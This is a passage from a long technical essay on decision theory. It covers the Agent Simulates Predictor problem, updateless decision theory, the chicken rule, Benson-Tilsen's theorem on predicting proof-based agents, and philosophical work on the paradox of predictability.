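The objection is also weaker against Drescher's original story than against the formal model. Drescher's agent may be quite sure that the predictor reasons well, but it takes both boxes anyway because it has already computed the prediction.

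A commenter on Slepnev's post thought that the predictor's extra axiom gave it an unfair advantage, and noted that the agent could not have a matching one. Suppose systems S and T each prove that the other is consistent. If S were inconsistent, T could prove that from the contradiction in S. T would then prove S both consistent and inconsistent, so T would be inconsistent too. S can prove that this follows, and it also proves that T is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The commenter added that if neither system has the extra axiom, the predictor can't find a proof of what the agent will do.

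### Is the problem fair?

Nobody expects a decision theory to do well when someone has set out to punish its users. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't punish agents for the theory they use, because Omega's forecast depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. Leong accepts this but doubts that the same defense works for ASP, because its predictor can forecast only agents that are simple enough.

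For example, suppose two programs both take one box. The first consists of a single instruction to do so, which the predictor recognizes immediately, so it fills box B. The second simulates the predictor, carries out a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, and then takes one box. If the predictor fills box B only when it has a proof that the program will take one box, the second program gets nothing, even though it makes the same choice as the first.

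A commenter on Slepnev's post therefore called ASP ill-posed. On this view, a decision problem should assign an outcome to every strategy, and a decision theory should take the problem and pick a strategy. A predictor that examines the decision theory itself doesn't fit this scheme. Slepnev later agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, using single-player game trees, programs with an oracle and formulas in provability logic. ASP didn't fit into any of them, but he hadn't found a class of fair problems for programs without oracles.

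A problem can pass the test of equal payoffs for equal actions and still be clearly rigged against one decision theory. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a 2018 post by the LessWrong user Diffractor, discusses an "evil problem" of this kind. Omega works out which of two boxes a follower of one particular decision theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One of the boxes is shiny and is itself worth $10. A follower of that theory knows that the $1,000 will be in whichever box they don't take, so they take the shiny one. Anyone else can follow this reasoning and take the plain box with the $1,000. The problem passes the test because everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount.

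A reply to Leong argues that ASP is fair if the agent faces it many times. Suppose the predictor is a logical inductor with a record of all earlier rounds. If the agent follows a regular policy, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's code looks like, and payoffs then depend only on the policy.

This is a reasonable defense of the repeated problem, but repetition gives an agent that expects more rounds an ordinary reason to take one box, namely its reputation. That reason doesn't apply if the agent doesn't care about later rounds or is playing the last one. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski raises a similar worry about using repeated play to explain how agents should act in a single game, and adds that repetition makes many more equilibria possible, some of them very bad.

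Dai saw little point in the classification, because a problem deserves attention if it captures something about the real world, and ASP captures something about bargaining. Dai also doubted that solving ASP would make an agent do worse elsewhere. If one theory did well on problems like ASP and another did well on the rest, an agent could work out which kind of problem it faced and apply the right theory, and that combination would itself be a decision theory. The agent would still have to recognize an ASP problem before computing the forecast, or be able to ignore the forecast afterward.

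### Making the forecast unprovable

A reader asked Slepnev what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N would leave it with only $1,000. An agent that could act on this conclusion would stick to short proofs, which the predictor can follow. Slepnev wanted a theory that would do this automatically, but the agent in his model cannot ignore a proof it has found.

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) suggested that the agent could prevent itself from finding the damaging proof. The idea resembles the chicken rule, but the agent applies it to the predictor's answer instead of its own action. The predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and forecasts "both boxes" if it fails. The agent begins with a short search, M steps long, for a proof that the forecast is "one box". If it finds such a proof, it takes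 both boxes.

If the agent could prove within M steps what the forecast is, the forecast would be false. So if the predictor and the agent both use sound systems, the agent can't find such a proof and doesn't know the forecast during those steps. It may still be able to prove "if I take one box, the forecast is 'one box'", which is all it needs to prefer one box. Because the agent can decide early, a weak predictor may also be able to follow its reasoning.

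Dai didn't see how this could work. If the predictor answers "one box", the agent can prove that by running the predictor, and the proof is only about as long as the run. The extra rule could prevent the agent from finding this proof only by making the predictor answer "both boxes" instead. Nesov replied that the agent stops before it finds this proof. M is tiny compared with the number of steps the agent could take, and the agent stops as soon as it has proved the conditional statement.

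Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose answers it should keep open. Nesov thought the agent might keep all sorts of facts open, provided it could still prove what they would be if it took a given action. He suggested that controlling an event might even mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given one's own choice.

Nesov's answer to Dai's first objection works as long as the conditional statement has a short proof. His post didn't show that it does, and listed proving that the agent takes one box and the predictor foresees it as an open problem. The method also relies on the agent having no other use for the prediction. If the boxes open only when the agent types in the prediction, the agent has to run the predictor, and then needs some way to take one box even though it knows what is inside.

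### Choosing a policy early

Demski proposes that the agent choose a policy after briefly running a logical inductor. This can handle the locked boxes, because the agent can learn the forecast later without reconsidering its policy. In this setting, the players differ only in how long they compute. One player can no longer have stronger axioms while the other has more computing power, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger systems. The agent chooses its policy after f(n) steps, the predictor makes its forecast after g(n) steps, and the agent acts after n steps.

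If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the forecast is still uncertain when the agent chooses, and the predictor can work out the agent's policy and respond to it. If the predictor puts money in box B in proportion to the probability that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to always take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever that probability is at least 95 percent, the agent can take both boxes almost 5 percent of the time and average nearly $1,000,050.

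Demski applies the method to an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. If the agent chooses its policy before it can infer that it exists, it will plant them. But if its starting information includes its own existence, for example through its sensors, no choice of f(n) makes it choose its policy early enough.

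Early choice also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 if it stays on its side of a bridge and 10 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent has a proof that crossing leads to 0, it will cross only as an experiment, so crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to 0, and it never crosses deliberately. As n grows, even a slowly growing f(n) eventually gives the agent enough time to find this proof. Paul Christiano doubted the argument, and Demski agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly.

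UDT 2, Dai's tentative successor to UDT 1.1, is similar to Demski's method, but it also decides how long to think before choosing. Dai thinks it does better on ASP than UDT 1.1, though it is less elegant than Dai had hoped. Demski objects in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short run. To decide how long to think, the agent would at least need early beliefs that reflect how poor they are.

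Around 2024, Richard Ngo suggested running the inductor for an even shorter time, f(f(n)), to decide how the agent should use what it knows after f(n) steps. Martín Soto replied that this may help in particular cases but leaves the same trade-off, because the earliest stage is then the most likely to make a silly decision. Demski preferred to look at human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. An agent may give up control to beings that don't exist if it ignores too much, or miss opportunities to cooperate if it ignores too little.

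### Asking how other agents would do

In the repeated version of ASP, rare random experiments mislead an agent that tries to learn from experience whether to take one box, as they do in the demand game. The predictor can't foresee the experiments, so the contents of box B are the same whichever action the agent tries, and taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. The agent takes both more and more often, until box B is always empty.

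Asymptotic decision theory avoids this by asking what would happen to a different agent in the same situation. The agent has a list of simple strategies and a list of possible descriptions of its problem. Each description, called an embedder, has a slot for an agent and gives the payoff of whichever agent occupies it. The theory then works in three steps:

1. It puts the agent itself into each embedder and rejects any embedder that fails to match the payoffs the agent really gets.
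2. From the remaining embedders, it picks the one that promises the highest payoff.
3. It follows the strategy that does best in that embedder.

In ASP, the correct embedder has the predictor predict the same strategy that chooses the boxes. "Always take one box" then earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000, so an agent that learns to use this embedder takes one box.

Demski's earlier post *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* examines whether the feature that solves ASP causes failures elsewhere. The agent assumes, perhaps wrongly, that it can get another agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. In Chicken against a copy of itself, the agent might use an embedder in which the other driver adapts to whatever strategy is in the slot. "Always dare" does very well in that embedder, so both copies choose it and crash.

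Diffractor argues that the crashes wouldn't continue. The embedder predicts that the other driver will swerve, so after enough crashes it no longer matches what happens, and the agent rejects it. In Demski's example, the agent should swerve according to the remaining embedders. But Diffractor couldn't prove that the theory does well in general, and suspected that a different version of Chicken was a counterexample. A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, proves that the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero under several further conditions, including that the agent's list contains a suitable embedder and the agent doesn't reject it after comparing it with what happens.

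Picking the most promising embedder is also dangerous if the list is infinite. Suppose the agent can press a button that gives it an electric shock every time. For every number n, the list includes an embedder in which the button gives n shocks and then a reward on every later press. However many shocks the agent has received, there is an embedder in which the next press gives the first reward, so the agent never stops pressing. The theory also treats each choice separately instead of planning a sequence, and it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

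### Research since 2023

LessWrong's page on ASP lists no post newer than January 2019, but research on closely related questions has continued. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) drops the assumption that a rational agent can carry out every relevant calculation, partly because that assumption leads to contradictions when the agent's environment contains a description of the agent. Its agents face decisions repeatedly, keep testing every hypothesis they can compute efficiently, and follow those that predict high rewards and prove accurate. This approach suits the repeated form of ASP better than the single choice that Drescher described. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies the ordinary Newcomb's problem, with a highly accurate predictor that may sometimes be wrong.

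Some people would rather accept the loss than repair UDT. In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one reader proposed that agents should ignore their observations when choosing a policy but always use what they have computed. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, but it takes both boxes in ASP. The reader expected few problems to reward ignoring a calculation, and thought the agent could sometimes make a binding commitment when it met one. Soto replied that bargaining may produce such problems quite often, and that a commitment made early enough to help might be a bad one.

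## Whether an outsider can predict what UDT will do

An outsider can try to predict a UDT agent's choice by running the agent's program, working out which choice best serves the agent's goal, or proving a theorem about agents of that design. Running the program shows the choice but requires the agent's code, its input and enough computing power. Nobody can run the version of UDT that uses a provability oracle, because no such oracle exists.

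The human in the demand game relied on the agent's goal to predict its move. The human knew little more than that the agent was a powerful predictor, and concluded that it would demand 1 if the human demanded 9. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as correct abstract reasoning about the UDT algorithm.

In 2015, LessWrong users disagreed about what the human's success implies. One called UDT very predictable in this game because it does what the human expects, and thought the human was in effect a perfect predictor too. Another replied that UDT may be predictable in some situations without being predictable in general. A third compared the human to someone who reasons about how a program must behave without running it. The first user asked why that difference matters if the forecasts are always right.

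UDT is easy to predict in this game. Every number from 0 to 9 has exactly one best reply, so the human could have forecast the reply to any of them without seeing any code. But the forecast assumes that the agent treats the human's number as fixed once the agent has computed it. A logically updateless agent might answer a 9 with a 5, and someone who knew only the agent's goal could easily fail to predict that.

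The human's method doesn't always work, because an agent's goal often doesn't determine its choice. Every reply to a 10 earns nothing, so an agent that wants money has no reason to prefer one over another. In Chicken against predictors that may be Crazy, a UDT player's choice depends on how common it thinks Crazy predictors are, so an outsider who doesn't know its prior can't predict that choice. Running the program would still give the right answer in all these cases.

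### Two payoffs for each action

Benson-Tilsen showed how to predict one kind of UDT agent exactly, using two numbers for each action. The agent has a numbered list of actions, each with a fixed payoff from the environment. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a set order, asks a provability oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff, breaking ties in favor of the higher-numbered action.

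For each action, the agent always records either the true payoff, which is the amount the action actually yields, or the first-tested payoff, which is the first amount on the agent's list. PA can prove the true payoff, so the agent stops there unless it has already stopped earlier in the list. If it stopped earlier, PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, and so proves that the agent won't take it. PA then proves every possible payoff for that action, since a false supposition implies anything, and the agent stops at the first one it tests.

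Benson-Tilsen compares actions in three ways:

- An action is above another if its true payoff is higher.
- An action dominates another if its true payoff and its first-tested payoff are both higher than the other's first-tested payoff.
- An action is safe if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

If two actions have equal payoffs, the higher-numbered action's payoff counts as higher. The theorem is that there is always exactly one safe action, and that the agent takes it.

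The proof uses Löb's theorem. Suppose action B is below action A but dominates it. If PA proved that the agent won't take A, the agent would record A's first-tested payoff. Whatever it recorded for B would be higher, so it would not take A. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent won't take A. PA is sound, so the agent doesn't take A.

A similar argument shows that the agent takes an action only if it dominates every action above it. The agent has to take some action, so it takes a safe one. At most one action can be safe, because if two were, the lower one would dominate the higher one, and the higher one would not be safe.

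The theorem accounts for the agent that takes the $5 in the 5-and-10 problem. That agent first tests a payoff of 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. Although the $10 bill is above the $5 bill, the $5 bill's true and first-tested payoffs are both 5, which is higher than the $10 bill's first-tested payoff of 0. The $5 bill therefore dominates the $10 bill and is the safe action.

If the agent instead tests 10 first for both bills, the $5 bill no longer dominates the $10 bill, because 5 is not higher than 10. The $10 bill is now the safe action, and the agent takes it.

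There are nine ways to choose the first-tested payoffs for the two bills from 0, 5 and 10. The agent takes the $5 bill in two of the nine if the $10 bill has the higher number, and in five if the $5 bill does, because ties then go to the $5 bill.

With more than two actions, an outsider can find the safe one by going down the list and comparing two at a time. The outsider keeps the higher action on the list unless the lower one dominates it, then compares the action kept with the next one. The agent chooses the last action kept.

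For the demand game, this takes ten comparisons. Suppose the opponent predicts the agent's number, gives its best reply, and answers a 10 with a 5. If the agent's actions are numbered from 0 to 10 like the numbers it can write, the theorem gives these forecasts:

| Payoff the agent tests first | Agent writes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for every number | 9 | $9 |
| $5 for the 5, $0 for every other number | 5 | $5 |
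| $0 for every number | 10 | $0 |

In the last row, PA proves that the agent won't write any number below 10. The agent therefore records $0 for all eleven numbers, and the tie-breaking rule selects 10. An outsider who knew only that the agent wanted money would have predicted 9 in every row.

These failures explain Benson-Tilsen's corollary that only an agent that tests the highest possible payoff first for every action is sure to do as well as it can. If payoffs have no upper limit and the agent tests some lower payoff first for an action, there is an environment in which another action dominates this one, even though this one pays far more. An agent that tests "infinity" first for every action avoids the problem, since no true payoff is higher. This has the same effect as the chicken rule.

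The corollary has small exceptions if there are only a few possible payoffs. For example, with two actions and possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, an agent also always gets the better payoff if it tests 10 first for action 1 and 5 first for action 2.

Unlike the agent, an outsider who uses the theorem needs no oracle, but must know the agent's design, its search order and the true payoffs. The theorem also assumes that PA can prove what each action would lead to. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak for this if others in the environment are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. The theorem may therefore not cover environments that include an opponent who predicts UDT in this way.

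### What an observer can prove and the agent can't

The chicken rule prevents an agent from proving what it won't do, but it doesn't prevent others from proving it. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* doubted this. The post proves that its agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The reader argued that a system that proves this also proves that the agent doesn't take both boxes. The chicken rule would then make the agent take both, so the system would have proved something false. It seemed to follow that no sound system could prove the post's result.

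Other users pointed out that the chicken rule applies only to proofs in the agent's built-in formal system. If that system is PA, an observer can prove the result in a stronger system such as ZFC without triggering the rule. If the agent uses ZFC instead, it still takes one box, but the observer has to assume that ZFC is sound.

The observer's system needs to be only slightly stronger than the agent's. Suppose the agent has two actions and checks them in order. If PA proved that the agent won't take the first, PA would be inconsistent. Another commenter showed that if PA proved this about the second, PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" would be inconsistent.

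An observer who assumes that PA with this extra axiom is consistent can therefore rule out both proofs. The observer can then conclude that the chicken rule never applies and that the agent finds only the correct payoffs and so takes one box. This argument fits on a page, even though the agent's own procedure requires an oracle.

### Agents that contradict their forecasts

An agent can make itself unpredictable to any predictor it can simulate. Nesov explains this with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. If a universal predictor could answer this correctly for every program, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. The prediction would be wrong, so there can be no universal predictor.

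The same trick works against predictors that do exist. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a version for any deterministic predictor that always finishes within a stated time. For each such predictor, one can design an experiment that runs the predictor on the experiment's own description, then sets the first bit of its result to the opposite of the forecast.

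This doesn't help the agent against a predictor with much more computing power, because the agent has to finish the predictor's calculation and still have time to act. Nesov notes that some predictors are correct by construction, for example because they announce only what they have proved from true axioms. Such a predictor will never find a proof of what the agent does, so it may make no forecast rather than a false one.

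A UDT agent would use this ability selectively. In matching pennies, a player who can simulate the predictor wins a dollar every round, instead of losing one, by showing the opposite side from the one predicted. But in the demand game, the UDT player gets $9 only because the opponent predicts that it will demand $9, so it has no reason to interfere with the prediction.

Philosophers have studied the same conflict since the 1960s as the paradox of predictability. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) imagine a voter in a referendum who always does the opposite of what others predict. In a deterministic universe, the voter's choice follows from the laws of nature and an earlier state of the universe. A predictor who knows both must predict the vote as 0 or 1 and show the voter the prediction. The voter then chooses the other number, so the prediction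 is wrong.

Rummens and Cuypers resolve the conflict by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. An external predictor is outside the universe, and its forecast affects nothing inside it. Such a predictor can always be right. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its forecast is a physical event that can influence the choice it is about. Suppose the embedded predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. The external predictor can then foresee that the slip will show 0 and the voter will choose 1. The embedded predictor can work this out too, but it can't write the correct answer on the slip.

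In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box that anyone could build, which flashes green when someone feeds it the prediction "red" and red when they feed it "green". A predictor that has to reveal its forecast before the box responds will be wrong, however much computing power, time and information it has.

Ismael also doubts that an embedded predictor could ever have all the information it needs. However many past events it knows about, it must also know that no others could interfere. Predicting a program is easier, because the code and the input determine the output as long as the computer works properly.

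The obvious remedy is for the predictor to keep its forecast secret. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson argues that paradoxes of self-reference can't stop one person from predicting another, because the predictor can seal the forecast in an envelope for the other person to open after choosing. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further, arguing that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. The voter example gives this view some support, because even the embedded predictor can know what the voter will do.

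Sealing a forecast in an envelope hides it only from people who can't work it out themselves. In the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the paradox, the person choosing has the same information as the predictor and works out the forecast independently, as Nesov's agent does. Rummens and Cuypers think this makes no real difference to the paradox, since the choice still depends on the forecast. Secrecy is therefore enough for a predictor facing a UDT agent only if the agent lacks the computing power, or some piece of information, needed to reproduce the forecast.

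### Forecasts that survive the reply

Some agents that learn a forecast will not falsify it. Rummens and Cuypers express the predictor's task as the equation P = f(P), where P is the forecast and f(P) is what the agent does once it knows the forecast. A correct forecast is possible only if the equation has a solution. There is no solution for the contrary voter, while every forecast is a solution for a fatalist, who always does what the forecast says.

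Most players are neither contrary nor fatalist, so whether an outsider can predict them depends on the game. The table shows which forecasts come true when an agent learns the forecast, works out how the predictor will respond to it, and then picks the action that gives it the highest payoff. The table leaves out forecasts of 0 and 10 in the demand game, where the result depends on how the players break ties.

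| Game | Forecasts that come true | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game | 1 to 9 | None |
| Chicken | Dare, swerve | None |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box |
| Matching pennies | None | Heads, tails |

If the predictor forecasts a 2 in the demand game, it writes 8, and the agent does best by writing 2, as forecast. In matching pennies, a predictor that forecasts heads shows heads, so the agent shows tails and the forecast is wrong. Apart from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has no payoffs, the forecasts that come true are the agent's actions in the game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria. If the game has no such equilibrium, no predictor can be right about an agent that learns the forecast and chooses its best response to the predictor's action.

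The agent's policy also affects which forecasts can be correct. In Newcomb's problem, if an agent takes only one box whatever it learns about the forecast, "one box" is the only correct forecast. A game can therefore include a perfect predictor only if at least one forecast would still be correct after the agent has responded to it.

A correct forecast also does not guarantee that the predictor would have foreseen a different choice. In the demand game, the predictor who forecasts a 2 is right, but the agent gets only $2. Fourny and colleagues assume this guarantee, and *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) describes the approach as a search for outcomes that are "immune against their anticipation".

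A forecast of probabilities may succeed in games where every definite forecast fails. Demski and Garrabrant compare rock-paper-scissors to the liar paradox, the puzzle of the sentence "This sentence is not true". If both players want to win and each predicts the other better than chance, any prediction gives the predicted player a reason to choose a different move. Game theory avoids the contradiction by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3.

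*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) applies a similar idea to programs that can query an oracle about their own behavior. This "reflective oracle" answers whether a program will give a certain output with more than a certain probability. A program might query whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

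### Predicting the response without predicting the choice

A proof that an agent will cooperate makes its choice unconditionally predictable. Nesov contrasts this with conditional predictability, where one can prove only what would happen if the agent made a certain choice. For example, one can't tell what either player will do from the statement "if the agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates".

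An agent needs only statements like this to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that can prove its opponent will cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects is choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1, so it cooperates. It doesn't need to prove that it will cooperate itself, and finding such a proof too early could lead to spurious counterfactuals about defecting. But if the players made themselves unpredictable in every way, neither could prove that the other's choice would match its own, and both would lose the benefit of cooperating.

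Nesov therefore suggests that an agent should hide its choice from itself only until it has decided. Suppose the agent has no oracle and generates proofs in order of length, and the correct statements about its payoffs have proofs no longer than L. If it also found a proof no longer than L of a wrong payoff for some action, it could combine that with the proof of the correct payoff to get a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that it won't take that action.

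Before it compares its options, the agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length. If it finds one that predicts its own action, it acts to make the prediction false. If its axioms are true, it finds no such proof, so there are no short proofs of wrong payoffs to mislead it. Longer proofs can still reveal what it will do, and an outsider with more time can look for them.

One commenter objected that a longer search changes the agent's code, which may lengthen the proofs about it. Nesov agreed that it could. The method then works only if the correct proofs are still no longer than L after the change.

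In the demand game, the human had a forecast of the agent's reply to each number and could pick the number with the best outcome for themselves. The agent had only an unconditional forecast that the human would write 9.
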